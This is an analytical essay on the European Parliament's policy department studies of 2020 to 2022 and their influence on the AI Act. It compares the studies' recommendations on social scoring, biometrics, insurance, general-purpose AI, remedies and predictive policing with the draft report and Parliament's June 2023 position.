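# European Parliament policy department studies and the AI Act negotiations

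## The policy departments and the draft AI Act of April 2021

The policy departments are units of the European Parliament's administration that supply its committees with research, most of it by outside experts under contract. Between 2020 and 2022 they published several studies on artificial intelligence, while the European Union was preparing its first general law on the subject, the Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act). The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the law on 21 April 2021. Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, then had to agree on a text, which they did in December 2023. Brando Benifei, an Italian Social Democrat, and Dragoș Tudorache, a Romanian liberal, led the work for Parliament. Committees other than the two they represented requested the main studies, so evidence is needed to show that the research influenced the text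 at all.

### Two rapporteurs and two research services

When a bill arrives in Parliament, a committee appoints one of its members as rapporteur. The rapporteur writes a draft report proposing changes, and the committee amends it, votes on it, and sends the result to the full Parliament, as electionseuropeennes.eu's *The Parliamentary Committees* explains. The rapporteur also leads the later talks with the Council.

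The AI Act began with a single committee, internal market and consumer protection (IMCO). An early edition of the European Parliamentary Research Service's *Artificial intelligence act* lists IMCO as provisionally responsible and Benifei as the only rapporteur. According to IMCO's minutes of December 2021 (European Parliament, 2021), the civil liberties committee (LIBE) asked for joint responsibility, the legal affairs and industry committees challenged IMCO's lead, and the culture committee asked for a formal say. IMCO's chair argued for keeping the lead, and negotiations failed. On 8 October the committee chairs recommended a joint procedure with legal affairs and a lesser role for LIBE.

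Madiega (2021), in *Artificial intelligence act*, lists IMCO and LIBE as jointly responsible for the bill, with Benifei and Tudorache as rapporteurs. Twelve shadow rapporteurs followed it on behalf of their political groups. The legal affairs committee had been a candidate to lead the bill for much of 2021 but did not get the role.

The Policy Department for Economic, Scientific and Quality of Life Policies (the economic policy department) worked for IMCO among other committees, and the Policy Department for Citizens' Rights and Constitutional Affairs (the citizens' rights policy department) worked for LIBE among others. Besides studies, they produce briefings, workshops, and speaking points for Parliament's office-holders, according to the European Parliament's *Policy departments and other sources of expertise available to committees*.

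The European Parliamentary Research Service (EPRS), Parliament's in-house research service, is separate from the policy departments. Its analysts write on their own initiative as well as for individual members. Madiega, a staff analyst, wrote a typical EPRS briefing on the AI Act and updated it through four editions. The two services' methods overlap, since policy departments write some papers themselves and EPRS also buys outside research. In one tender notice, *External expertise for ex ante impact assessment*, EPRS sought contractors in nine lots, with a closing date in January 2024. The practical difference is who requests the work. A committee normally requests a policy department study and is named on the cover, so one can ask whether that committee also had power over the bill.

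### How a study comes about

The committee's coordinators decide whether to order a study. Civil Society Europe's *A Patchwork of Opacities* (2025) describes them as the leaders of each political group within a committee, who also share out reports and opinions among the groups. The policy department then commissions and oversees the work.

Parliament signs framework contracts, which fix a pool of contractors and a budget for some years, and then places orders as needs arise, so the department does not need to hold a new competition for every question. A notice on TenderInfo about work for the industry committee describes papers of varying length that answer ad hoc requests and that the lead experts present at committee meetings. The notice leaves "sole scientific responsibility" with the contractors. *Multiple framework service contract for the Provision of external expertise*, in which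 the Austrian economic research institute WIFO describes its work for the women's rights committee, uses almost the same wording for ad hoc requests. Both texts specify only a limited and defined time, so the deadline depends on the order.

The budgets for outside expertise are modest. An undated notice for IMCO, Tinexta Innovation Hub's *PE - call for tender for expertise on internal market and consumers*, gives an estimated €2 million over at most four years for six lots, which range from customs to consumer law and include the digital single market. An even split would leave a little over €80,000 a year for the digital lot. Agence Europe's *Industry committee launches a call for tender for provision of external expertise* (2023) reports that the industry committee's call of May 2023 was worth €1.8 million for all contracts. The number of studies cannot be worked out from either figure,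 because each budget covers both short briefings and long legal analyses.

Codagnone, Liva and Rodriguez de las Heras Ballell (2022), in *Identification and assessment of existing and draft EU legislation*, surveyed EU digital law for AIDA, Parliament's special committee on artificial intelligence, which Tudorache chaired. Two of them came from a research firm, Open Evidence, and the third was a law professor in Madrid. The imprint lists Matteo Ciucci, an official of the economic policy department, as the administrator responsible, and gives January 2022 as the month of both completion and publication. The study included a chart, dated 29 November 2021, of changes to the draft AI Act's definition of AI, about two months before publication.

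The same page carries a disclaimer that the opinions are the authors' own and do not necessarily represent Parliament's official position. Codagnone and colleagues also distinguished the chapters of legal analysis from passages that readers should take, to some extent, as the lead author's subjective appraisal. A recommendation in such a study is therefore evidence of what three experts thought, not of what AIDA thought, let alone Parliament.

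After publication, a study is generally presented at a committee meeting. That is the last step in Parliament's description of the procedure, which includes no requirement for a rapporteur to respond to the study, accept its advice or explain a refusal.

### The Commission's proposal

The studies of 2021 and 2022 examined the European Commission's *Laying down harmonised rules on artificial intelligence (Artificial Intelligence Act)* (2021). It is essentially a product safety law and follows the model the EU already uses for toys and lifts. The maker checks the product against legal requirements, puts the CE marking on it and may then sell it anywhere in the Union. Most duties fall on the "provider", who develops a system or has it developed and puts it on the market under their own name. The "user" is the organisation that runs the system, such as a bank or a police force, and not the people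 affected by the system's decisions.

Article 5 prohibits four practices. Two involve manipulation, either through subliminal techniques or by exploiting vulnerabilities due to age or disability, and are banned only where they cause or are likely to cause physical or psychological harm. The third is social scoring, which is banned only when done by public authorities or on their behalf. The fourth is police use of "real-time" remote biometric identification, such as live facial recognition, in public places. Exceptions allow police to use it to search for specific victims, prevent threats to life or terrorist attacks, and find suspects of certain serious crimes. Each use needs prior authorisation from a judge or an independent authority, though in urgent cases police can request it later. The ban does not cover identification from recorded footage.

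High-risk systems are legal, on conditions, and a system can enter this class in two ways. It may be a safety component of a product (or the product itself) that already needs an outside safety check under EU law, as with many medical devices. Or its use may appear in Annex III. The annexes follow the European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum* and the articles in the full document, and Annex III covers eight areas:

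- biometric identification and categorisation
- critical infrastructure
- education and vocational training
- employment
- essential private and public services
- law enforcement
- migration, asylum and border control
- justice and democratic processes

Within each area, the annex lists uses such as credit scoring or exam marking. Any system with a listed use is high-risk, and Article 6 contains no further test of whether the individual product is dangerous.

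Article 7 lets the Commission add to the list by delegated act, a form of secondary legislation that does not require Parliament and the Council to reopen the law. A new use must both fall within one of the eight existing areas and pose at least as great a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights as the uses already listed. In assessing that risk, the Commission must consider, among other things, how widely the system is used, whether it has already caused harm, whether people can opt out of its results and how easily those results can be reversed. Article 7 provides only for adding uses, not removing them, and adding a ninth area would require a new law.

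All high-risk systems must meet requirements on risk management, data quality, technical documentation, automatic logs, information for users, human oversight, and accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Some of these are absolute, such as the rule that training data must be "relevant, representative, free of errors and complete", while others leave much open to interpretation, such as the requirement for an "appropriate" level of accuracy.

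Article 52 adds lighter transparency duties that apply whatever the risk class. People must be told that they are dealing with a chatbot, unless it is obvious, that an emotion recognition or biometric categorisation system is being used on them, and that a deepfake is artificial. There are exceptions for law enforcement and, for deepfakes, free expression. All other AI systems face no new obligations. The European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021), a summary of the proposal, puts the vast majority of AI systems in this group and gives spam filters and video games as examples.

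The proposal requires a conformity assessment to check that a high-risk system meets the requirements, and who carries it out depends on the type of system. If a product already has its own safety procedure, the AI requirements become part of that procedure. For biometric identification, the provider may do the assessment itself only if it has applied harmonised standards in full, or equivalent specifications from the Commission. Otherwise it must go to a notified body, an outside organisation officially approved to do this. The notified body gets full access to the training and testing data and, where necessary, to the source code, and it carries out periodic audits. In the other seven areas of Annex III, the provider assesses its own system, whether or not it has applied the standards. The Commission could later require outside assessment in those areas by delegated act, after considering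 how well self-assessment works and whether there are enough notified bodies to do the work.

Harmonised standards are technical documents from the European standards organisations. Under Article 40, a system that follows them is presumed to meet the legal requirements that the standards cover. A provider who doesn't follow them can still comply but has to show it some other way. Where standards are missing or inadequate, the Commission may write "common specifications" with the same effect. In practice, the standards writers have a good deal of influence, because engineers need a number or a test method before they can apply a word like "appropriate".

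### A CV-screening system on its way to market

If a company develops software that reads job applications and ranks the candidates for an employer, the company is the provider and the employer is the user. None of the four bans applies, but point 4(a) of Annex III covers systems for recruitment, "notably for advertising vacancies, screening or filtering applications". The product is therefore high-risk from the moment the company gives it that purpose, regardless of how well it ranks candidates or whether a human recruiter makes the final decision.

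The company now has to set up a risk management process and a quality management system. It must examine its training data for possible biases, and where strictly necessary for this, it may process sensitive data such as ethnic origin, under safeguards. It must test the software before sale against metrics and thresholds it has defined in advance. The instructions must state how accurate the system is and how it performs for the groups of people it will assess, and describe the measures for human oversight. The recruiter must be able to override a ranking and must stay aware of the temptation to trust it too much.

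If harmonised standards exist, the company can follow them and rely on the presumption. If not, it describes its own solutions in the technical documentation. Either way, the company carries out the conformity assessment itself, under the "internal control" procedure of Annex VI. It verifies that its quality management system meets the law, compares the technical documentation with the requirements, and confirms that the design process and the plan for monitoring after sale match that documentation.

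No outsider has examined the product so far, and the law doesn't require it. The company signs an EU declaration of conformity under its sole responsibility and keeps it for ten years. It registers the system in a public EU database, with a description of its purpose and a copy of the declaration. It then affixes the CE marking, which for software will usually go on the accompanying documents. The marking is followed by a notified body's number only if such a body took part, so here it has none, and the company can put the software on sale.

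National market surveillance authorities may demand the documentation afterwards, and a substantially modified system must be assessed again. Still, a CV-screening tool could sort thousands of applicants before anyone independent examined it, or it could never be independently examined. Job applicants have no role in the procedure, since the information duties for high-risk systems require the provider to inform the employer.

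### Timetable of the bill

The Commission published the proposal on 21 April 2021, and the two rapporteurs' draft report followed on 20 April 2022. The European Parliament's *Artificial intelligence act* gives the later dates. The Council adopted its position in December 2022 and Parliament adopted its own in June 2023, and a provisional agreement followed on 9 December 2023. Parliament held its final vote on 13 March 2024, and the Council gave its approval on 21 May. The act was signed on 13 June, published on 12 July and entered into force in August 2024.

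## What the studies of 2020 to 2022 recommended

Three policy department studies from these years deal with the AI Act or its subject matter. Gloria González Fuster of the Vrije Universiteit Brussel wrote the first in July 2020, nine months before the bill. In August 2021 Christiane Wendehorst, a law professor at the University of Vienna, and Yannic Duller studied biometric techniques for the legal affairs committee (JURI) and the petitions committee (PETI). Codagnone and colleagues wrote the third and broadest for AIDA in January 2022. LIBE requested only the first of the three, and IMCO requested none.

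### What counts as a gap

Besides the survey of EU digital law, AIDA wanted an assessment of how the laws fit together. Codagnone and colleagues catalogued the laws by policy area, compared the most important ones and looked for regulatory gaps, which they divided into three kinds:

- gaps in the strict sense, where a law's scope is too narrow, no rule covers an issue that needs one, or the drafting leaves something out by accident
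- interplay gaps, where two laws together leave a space uncovered or leave companies unsure which rules apply
- postponed questions, which a law leaves for the implementation stage

They added that an exclusion is not a gap if legislators chose it, though for several items they left open whether that was the case. The distinction is sensible, but it weakens the findings because outsiders often can't tell a choice from an oversight.

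Their summary table has 29 entries, many of which have nothing to do with the AI Act. It lists 16 as never addressed, eight as identified but not addressed, and five as addressed by some pending text. The table can mislead on its own. For instance, it lists a gap on insurance as never addressed, but the chapter behind it describes a draft Council compromise text that would close the gap. Slovenia, which then held the Council's rotating presidency, had put out that text on 29 November 2021.

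### Seven gaps inside the Act

The chapter on AI lists seven gaps in the Commission's bill and compares most of them with the Slovenian text.

| Gap in the bill | Slovenian compromise, according to Codagnone and colleagues |
|---|---|
| The bans omit private social scoring and many biometric uses; the treatment of military and research systems is open to question | Bans private social scoring, loosens the biometric ban, justifies the military exclusion, exempts basic research |
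| Systems with no specific purpose | Makes whoever gives the system a regulated purpose its provider |
| Insurance is missing from the high-risk uses | Adds premium setting, underwriting and claims assessment |
| Annex III may fall behind the technology | Sets a 24-month interval for reviewing the list |
| The list of techniques that defines AI may do the same | Changes the definition |
| A system outside the high-risk class may still be dangerous | No change noted |
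| Systems that mix high-risk and other uses | No change noted |

Much of the criticism of the bans came from the data protection authorities, as Codagnone and colleagues acknowledged. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, and the European Data Protection Supervisor, who oversees the EU's own institutions, had published a joint opinion on 18 June 2021. They argued that if social scoring, the rating of people by their behaviour or character, is discriminatory enough to ban when public authorities do it, the ban should also cover social media and cloud companies, which process vast amounts of personal data over long periods. The Slovenian text made this change by deleting the reference to public authorities.

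On biometric identification, the data protection authorities had found the bill's concepts inconsistent, which supported calls to extend the ban to private places, uses other than policing, and identification from recordings. The Slovenian text instead allowed others to run live identification on behalf of the police and added the protection of critical infrastructure to the permitted purposes. Codagnone and colleagues also reported the authorities' view that the rules should cover gait, voice and keystrokes as well as faces, and that a general ban on emotion recognition was worth considering. They described all of these as policy choices and did not say what Parliament should choose.

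Pingen (2022), in *Assessment of EU Legislation in the Digital Field*, summarised the finding as being that the Act failed to take social scoring and biometric identification into account. This overstates the criticism, which was that the bill's restrictions on both practices left gaps.

#### General-purpose systems

The bill sorts systems by purpose, so a system with no particular purpose has no obvious risk class. The familiar example is a language model that can draft letters, summarise contracts and rank job applicants. Codagnone and colleagues questioned whether the bill covered such systems and, if so, how far.

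The Slovenian presidency proposed a new Article 52a. A general-purpose system would normally stay outside the Act, but anyone who marketed it or put it into service for a regulated purpose would become its provider, with all a provider's duties. The study counted the gap as addressed, but this was too favourable a judgement. A small company that built a CV-screening tool on someone else's model would be responsible for training data it had never seen, while the model's developer might have no duties under the Act.

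#### Insurance and the updating of Annex III

Annex III included credit scoring but not the scoring of insurance customers, which the product laws in Annex II didn't cover either. An insurer could therefore use AI to set someone's health premium without meeting any of the high-risk requirements. The Slovenian text would have added this use to Annex III.

Wendehorst made the same criticism in *The Proposal for an Artificial Intelligence Act from a consumer policy perspective*, undated slides on a separate study. She wrote that credit scoring was the only use in Annex III that concerned consumer interests in the narrower sense, and proposed adding personalised pricing and individual risk assessment by insurers.

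Codagnone and colleagues saw four ways to deal with such an omission. Legislators could confirm that they had meant to leave the use out, or redraft the list before adopting the law. The Commission could amend the list later, or guidance could clarify how to read the existing entries.

The second option depends on how often the Commission reviews Annex III. The Commission had proposed a review every year, which the Slovenian text changed to every two years. The study warned that the longer interval "might fossilize" the Act's scope while the technology grew exponentially. It largely answered this concern by noting that Article 7 would let the Commission add uses at any time, so the slower review might be a fair trade for lower costs. It did not address the article's more awkward limit, which was that new uses had to fall within the eight existing areas.

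They applied the same reasoning to the definition of AI, which relied on a list of techniques in Annex I that the Commission could also amend. Member states still disagreed on whether the Act should cover all automated systems or only those that learn. If it covered only those that learn, someone would have to specify which rules applied to the other systems.

#### Mixed systems and risky systems outside the list

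A personnel package might schedule meetings, answer questions about holidays and rank applicants for promotion. Only the ranking is a high-risk use. Codagnone and colleagues pointed out that the bill did not specify whether the provider had to apply the high-risk requirements to that function alone, if it can be separated, or to the whole package. If they apply to the whole package, even a minor high-risk function brings everything under the strict rules.

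The study compared the problem with databases in which personal and non-personal data are closely linked. EU law applies data protection rules to the whole database when the two cannot be separated. The study did not recommend the same approach for AI, only clarification. A rule that covered the whole package would give companies a reason to sell the ranking function separately.

Finally, Codagnone and colleagues discussed Article 67, which lets national authorities act against a system that complies with the Act but is still dangerous. They thought it could not apply to systems outside the high-risk class, so the only remedy would be to amend Annex III. This reading is doubtful, because the article refers to "an AI system" without further qualification. They wanted some duties to apply more selectively, outside the all-or-nothing high-risk class, possibly through the voluntary codes of conduct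 that the bill already encouraged. That suggestion doesn't depend on their reading of Article 67.

### The six recommendations

The study ends with six recommendations for legislators:

1. Clarify how the Act relates to the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, and to the ePrivacy rules on electronic communications.
2. Clarify how the high-risk requirements fit with cybersecurity law, especially for small firms, and avoid duplicated certification.
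3. Give people affected by AI systems clear remedies, and refer to the EU's existing rules on collective redress.
4. Clarify what liability follows from breaking the Act.
5. Revise product liability and other liability rules for damage caused by AI.
6. Make the Act consistent with the Digital Services Act, the law on online platforms.

None of these addresses general-purpose systems, insurance, mixed systems or the updating of Annex III, so the end of the study leaves out most of what it found in the Act itself.

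The first recommendation refers to seven interplay gaps, which are not the seven in the table above. It gives two examples. General reliance on data protection law may not prevent violations, and the "user" under the AI Act is often the data controller under the GDPR, with different duties in each role. The study's own table lists both gaps as already addressed by the Slovenian text, so they were poor examples of what legislators still had to do.

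The recommendation on redress has a firmer basis. The bill gave no rights or remedies to people affected by AI systems, and Codagnone and colleagues wrote that this was where they would most welcome improvement. They cited a similar recommendation from AI4People, an academic project on AI ethics.

In her slides, Wendehorst made a more precise proposal, which was to add the AI Act to the annex of the Representative Actions Directive. The directive lets approved organisations sue on behalf of consumers when a company breaks one of the laws listed in the annex. The change could help a borrower whom a bank's scoring system had turned down, but probably not a rejected job applicant, because the directive protects people as consumers.

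On liability, the study asked what a breach of the Act would mean in a damages case, for example whether a court should presume that the system was at fault if the provider had failed to keep the required logs. An expert group set up by the Commission had suggested in 2019 that missing logs should reverse the burden of proof. The study also asked whether systems classed as high-risk under the Act should be subject to strict liability, meaning liability without fault. Parliament had proposed strict liability for certain high-risk AI systems in October 2020, but with its own definition and list of such systems. The study left open whether these needed to match the Act's.

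The warning about duplicated certification is harder to follow, because an earlier chapter seems to show that the bill already avoids the problem. Under Article 42(2) of the bill, a system with a certificate under the EU's Cybersecurity Act is presumed to meet the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements. Codagnone and colleagues wrote that this "avoids duplication of compliance costs".

The main remaining issue is the overlap with the NIS2 Directive, then still a proposal, which sets cybersecurity duties for organisations in sectors such as energy, transport and banking. Because NIS2 applies by type of organisation and the AI Act by a system's purpose, an electricity company that develops AI to control its own network could fall under both. Most micro and small firms are exempt from NIS2 but not from the AI Act. The study showed that this could be confusing, but gave no case in which a company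 would have to certify the same thing twice.

### Biometric systems that identify nobody

Wendehorst and Duller's *Biometric Recognition and Behavioural Detection* (2021) is narrower than the AIDA study and much closer to legislative drafting. According to the legal news site JD Supra, it includes a section that proposes wording for amendments. Wendehorst and Duller supported the bill's general approach but found that it dealt with the ethical problems inconsistently.

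The inconsistency starts with the definition of "biometric data", which the GDPR limits to data that allow or confirm the unique identification of a person. The Commission used the same definition in the AI bill and based two others on it. An "emotion recognition system" infers emotions or intentions from biometric data, and a "biometric categorisation system" uses biometric data to sort people by traits such as age, sex or ethnic origin. Read literally, both definitions exclude software that classifies people from data too poor to identify them.

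For example, an advertising screen in a shop might use a camera to estimate a passer-by's age from facial wrinkles and show an advert to match. If the image is too coarse to identify anyone, the software processes no biometric data in the legal sense. The Article 52 duty to tell people about biometric categorisation then doesn't apply, even though the passer-by is in the same position as someone classified with a sharper camera.

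The definition fits identification well enough. Pingen (2021) explains in *Study on Biometric Recognition and Behavioural Detection* that the main ethical problem with identification arises at enrolment, when a system creates and stores a template of someone's unique features. Anyone who obtains the template can recognise that person again, and people can't easily change their faces.

Classification raises different problems. Security Delta's *Trends in Security Information* gives the examples of sorting airport passengers into risk groups and assessing job applicants. The risks come from the choice of categories, the assumptions behind them and what happens to people as a result. Whether a company infers someone's age from wrinkles or from a shopping history matters less. Digital Watch's *European Parliament publishes study on biometric profiling* reports that Wendehorst and Duller's proposal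 is based on the same reasoning, that most of the ethical issues come from the use of the data rather than their collection.

They therefore proposed a new term, "biometrics-based data", for data about the body or behaviour, whether or not it identifies anyone, and wanted the definitions of emotion recognition and biometric categorisation to use this term. The shop's screen would then count as a biometric categorisation system. They also wanted to define "biometric inferences" as the conclusions a system draws about a person from such data, so that the law could limit the conclusions themselves, however a company obtained its data.

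#### Bans, restrictions and consent

Wendehorst and Duller wanted Article 5 to prohibit two more practices, according to JD Supra. The first was total or comprehensive surveillance of people in their private or working lives. The second was the infringement of mental privacy and integrity, including through brain-computer interfaces and other techniques for detecting thoughts and intentions.

They also recommended that the Commission periodically review and update the list of prohibited practices, possibly under Parliament's supervision. The bill allowed this for the high-risk list but not for the bans, so the Commission could classify a newly invented abuse as high-risk by delegated act, but banning it would require a new law. One objection is that the EU treaties let the Commission amend only the "non-essential" elements of a law in this way, and outlawing a whole practice seems fairly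 essential. Parliamentary supervision would make the change easier to accept politically but would not necessarily resolve the legal problem.

For most biometric techniques, however, the authors did not want a ban. When Wendehorst presented the study, according to the University of Vienna, she concluded that Europe should restrict and further regulate these techniques. The study proposed a new section of the Act on "restricted" applications, to cover:

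- real-time remote identification, including by the police
- other biometric identification, emotion recognition and biometric categorisation, with limits on when they are allowed
- decisions based on biometric techniques
- possible limits on the inferences that a system may draw

In her consumer-policy slides, Wendehorst recommended a similar section and compared it with other positions in the debate. The Commission was willing to leave the gaps to data protection law. The slide lists the data protection authorities, consumer organisations and Parliament as supporters of a ban on most biometric techniques. Wendehorst took a middle position modelled on Article 9 of the GDPR, which forbids processing sensitive data unless a listed exception applies.

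Consent is one of those exceptions. Wendehorst and Duller also proposed that people manage their consent with independent software or through a service provider. If someone withdrew consent, the system would automatically notify everyone who had received the data so that they could erase it. This is ambitious for a camera in a public place, where the operator may have no way of knowing whose consent it needs.

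EPRS also published a study on biometrics through STOA, Parliament's panel on science and technology. According to the abstract posted by the research group LSTS at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, it examined the bill's treatment of remote identification, categorisation and emotion recognition. Some of its recommendations, as listed by Digital Policy Alert, were more restrictive than Wendehorst and Duller's. The study called for explicit bans on certain uses of live facial recognition and on sorting people into sensitive categories from biometric data. It also called for identification from recorded footage to come under the same rules as live identification.

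### AI in policing, before the bill

*Artificial Intelligence and Law Enforcement* (González Fuster, 2020), written for LIBE when there was no bill to assess, examined whether existing law protected people well enough when police forces, courts and border authorities used AI. It concluded that legislators should not assume that it did. The GDPR's general safeguards do not necessarily apply to policing. The separate Law Enforcement Directive has similar but not equivalent safeguards, and both laws allow restrictions and exceptions.

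She criticised the EU's wider debate on AI for treating it mainly as a matter for the digital single market. Policing tended to appear "as a concluding thought, if not an afterthought", although a mistaken or biased system used there can deprive someone of their liberty. She recommended that legislators examine the gaps in data protection law with policing specifically in mind, consider special rules for certain practices, and clarify what role ethics guidelines should have alongside binding law.

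Another recommendation concerned EU-funded research. One example was a project on chatbots for detecting terrorists early, which ended in November 2019. Eight months later, its website listed four public documents, but none dealt with the project's legal and ethical framework, and visitors could not download any of them.

### Conformity assessment and standards

None of these studies is mainly about conformity assessment or technical standards. González Fuster wrote before the Commission proposed its conformity assessment procedure, and JD Supra's list of Wendehorst and Duller's key recommendations contains nothing on either subject. Codagnone and colleagues described the procedure in several places, but the 29 gaps they list include neither self-assessment by providers nor the role of harmonised standards.

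They did criticise one of the requirements that providers would have to check. They called the rule on complete and error-free training data unrealistic because most public datasets are incomplete. They cited the philosopher Luciano Floridi's suggestion that the law use thresholds instead, but did not mention that a harmonised standard could supply them. Several member states had made similar complaints about the rule.

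They also used Floridi's distinction between systems that are risky because they may fail and systems that are risky because nobody should use them. They thought the bill would make conformity assessment harder because it didn't separate the two. An assessor can measure a facial recognition system's error rate, but a low rate doesn't show whether a government should use the system to scan a public square.

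Wendehorst's consumer-policy slides describe a related problem with the rule that ties AI in products to existing safety checks. She thought the rule worked reasonably well for machinery but badly for a talking doll or an online game, which may endanger a child's privacy or development and may never need an outside check.

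## From the studies to Parliament's position of June 2023

A study and a law can agree without the study having influenced the law. Six kinds of evidence help to tell the difference:

- citation: whether a Parliament document names the study
- wording: whether the amended text uses the study's distinctive terms
- timing: whether the study came out early enough to matter
- hearings: whether its authors spoke to the two lead committees
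- participants' accounts: what the rapporteurs and others involved said about their sources
- rival sources: whether someone else had already proposed the same change

None of these is conclusive alone. A citation may only show that someone compiled a list of references, and the right timing proves very little. A distinctive term is better evidence, unless others were using it too. Rival sources are the biggest problem, because so many organisations commented on the AI Act that few proposals came from a single source.

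### AIDA and Tudorache's two roles

AIDA was the most direct link between the studies and the bill, because its chair, Tudorache, was also one of the bill's two rapporteurs. The study AIDA ordered from Codagnone and colleagues came out three months before the draft report, so Tudorache could have used it, but that doesn't show that he did.

AIDA's final report, the European Parliament's *Report on artificial intelligence in a digital age* (5 April 2022), is the only document discussed here with anything like a bibliography. It opens with a long list of background documents, including eleven studies from the Directorate-General for Internal Policies, which housed the economic and citizens' rights policy departments. The study by Codagnone and colleagues is the most recent of the eleven. Most of the others deal with subjects such as smart cities, the financial sector and the Green Deal. The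 list does not connect any study to a particular paragraph, so it shows only that AIDA knew of the Codagnone study, which it had ordered itself. The experts and the committee were also working on the same questions at the same time, so either could have influenced the other.

Wendehorst and Duller's study is missing from the list, although the list includes an EPRS paper on facial recognition published a month later. The omission is odd because the report's rapporteur, the German Christian Democrat Axel Voss, was also responsible for the opinion on the AI Act by the legal affairs committee, which had requested the study. The European Parliament's *Protokoll från sammanträdet den 21 mars 2022* (2022), the Swedish minutes of a hearing on the bill, records his responsibility for the opinion. González Fuster's study is on the list, but it is credited to EPRS instead of the citizens' rights policy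 department.

### What the two lead committees read and heard

EPRS compiled a reading list (a "Topical Digest") on the AI Act in February 2022. All six papers on it are by EPRS. The list includes Madiega's briefing on the bill, a two-year-old introduction to AI and a note on smart objects and radio tags, but neither of the policy department studies that examined the bill. EPRS was presumably promoting its own work, so the omission is not evidence about the studies' quality. Still, an assistant new to the bill who started with this list would not have come across them.

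IMCO and LIBE held their joint hearing on 21 March 2022, a month before the draft report. Both rapporteurs spoke. The European Parliament minutes list seven invited speakers:

- Catelijne Muller, president of ALLAI, a Dutch organisation that promotes responsible AI
- Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of advanced AI
- Andrea Renda of the Centre for European Policy Studies, a Brussels think tank
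- Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley
- Lukas Klingholz of Bitkom, the German digital industry association
- Sarah Chander of European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of campaign groups
- Kilian Gross, a head of unit in the Commission department responsible for the bill

None of the speakers at the hearing had written any of the three studies. The committees invited campaigners, industry and well-known academics, but not the lawyers whom Parliament had already paid to analyse the bill. This choice suggests whose advice the committees wanted at that point, although one hearing is a small sample of the people who talk to a rapporteur.

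### The draft report and the final vote

The draft report, dated 20 April 2022, contains 309 amendments (European Parliament, 2022). Benifei and Tudorache said that it covered the points on which they "could easily agree". An idea missing from it may therefore have had the support of only one rapporteur.

The two committees were still debating the draft report on 11 May 2022, as Agence Europe reported, and other members tabled their own amendments in June. Some early accounts overstated the draft's status. CR-online's *European Parliament adopts its position on Artificial Intelligence Act* (2022) reported that Parliament had adopted its position on 20 April. The mistake is understandable, because a draft report already contains the formal resolution that Parliament will pass if it agrees. The committees adopted a joint report in May 2023, and the full Parliament adopted its position on 14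 June 2023 by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions.

The draft report cites no studies, but this is weak evidence that they had no influence. Its formal references are to the EU treaties, the Commission's proposal and Parliament's rules of procedure, as is normal for a bill. The comparison therefore has to rest on the texts' content.

| Issue | Policy department study | Rival sources | Draft report, April 2022 | Parliament's position, June 2023 |
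|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social scoring by private bodies | Codagnone and colleagues described the gap but did not choose a solution | Data protection authorities, June 2021; Slovenian text, November 2021 | No change | Extends the ban to private bodies |
| Insurance | Codagnone and colleagues listed it as a gap | Slovenian text; Wendehorst's consumer-policy slides | Makes decisions on eligibility for health and life insurance high-risk | Keeps this, with small changes |
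| General-purpose AI | Codagnone and colleagues counted the gap as addressed by the Slovenian text | Slovenian text | Rejects an exemption | Adds duties for developers of foundation models |
| Remedies | Codagnone and colleagues recommended clear remedies and a link to collective redress | AI4People; stakeholders and experts in Madiega's briefing | Adds a right to complain and to go to court | Keeps both, adds a right to an explanation and the link to collective redress |
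| Predictive policing | González Fuster recommended considering special rules for some police uses | Parliament's resolution of October 2021 | Bans predictions based on profiling | Keeps a ban |
| Biometrics-based data | Wendehorst and Duller proposed the term | Campaign groups, spring 2022 | Defines the term and uses it in two other definitions | Keeps the category |

The study was probably not the source of the change on social scoring, because both rival proposals were already public when it came out. Tudorache and Benifei also kept the Commission's wording in their draft report, where one might have expected the change to appear if the study had persuaded Tudorache.

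The draft report and the Slovenian text both address insurance, but they differ in scope. The draft report covers only a person's eligibility for health and life insurance, and leaves out premiums and claims, which the Slovenian text covered. Under the draft report, an insurer that accepted every applicant but used AI to set premiums might escape the high-risk rules. The rapporteurs seem to have shared the concern about insurance without adopting the Slovenian text's solution.

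#### General-purpose AI

The rapporteurs, Benifei and Tudorache, openly disagreed with the Slovenian text, which would normally have kept general-purpose systems outside the Act. They wrote that the law should not exclude any type of AI system in advance, "including general purpose AI".

Their amendments were less different than this sounds. Anyone who changed a system's purpose in a way that made it high-risk would become its provider, and the original provider would lose that status. A small company that turned a language model into a CV-screening tool would still take on most of the burden, much as under the Slovenian text. Providers without access to the data could also make the user responsible by contract.

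Parliament's final position went much further by putting separate duties on the developers of foundation models, the large models that other companies adapt for many purposes. None of the three studies had proposed such duties. All three came out before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, which made the issue far more prominent.

#### Remedies

The rapporteurs' new chapter on remedies is the best match for the AIDA study, which had recommended remedies more strongly than any other improvement. People affected by an AI system could complain to a national authority, which had to give a preliminary response within three months and a decision within six. They could go to court if the authority failed to act or they disagreed with its decision.

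Parliament's position also added the AI Act to the annex of the Representative Actions Directive, exactly as Wendehorst had proposed in her slides.

However, the idea was already common. According to the European Parliament reading list, Madiega reported in a November 2021 briefing, two months before the AIDA study came out, that stakeholders and experts wanted stronger redress. The study may have added weight to a demand that the rapporteurs were already hearing from several sides.

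#### Predictive policing

The draft report added one practice to the list of bans: using AI to predict from a person's profile, personality or past behaviour whether they will commit a crime. The Commission had classed this as high-risk. Benifei and Tudorache argued that the practice violated human dignity and the presumption of innocence.

González Fuster's study for LIBE, Tudorache's committee, had recommended something much vaguer than a ban. The more obvious source for the ban is a resolution prepared by LIBE and passed by Parliament in October 2021, which opposed police use of AI to predict the behaviour of individuals or groups. Her study could have influenced the AI Act indirectly through this resolution, but the resolution's position was already stronger than her recommendation.

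#### Updating the high-risk list

Some of the rapporteurs' most useful changes have no counterpart in the studies. Benifei and Tudorache let the Commission add whole new areas to Annex III, beyond the original eight. They also kept the annual review of the list and allowed extra reviews on the recommendation of the new AI Board, a body of national authorities. The annual review is consistent with the AIDA study's warning about longer intervals, but it was already in the Commission's proposal, so the rapporteurs didn't need a study to keep it.

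### Standards and conformity assessment

The draft report made several changes to the rules on standards and conformity assessment:

- The process of writing standards must ensure a balanced representation of interests and effective participation by all relevant stakeholders.
- The Commission must consult more widely when it writes common specifications.
- Certificates from notified bodies last at most four years, down from five.
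- A system can carry the CE marking only after an assessment of its compliance with data protection law.
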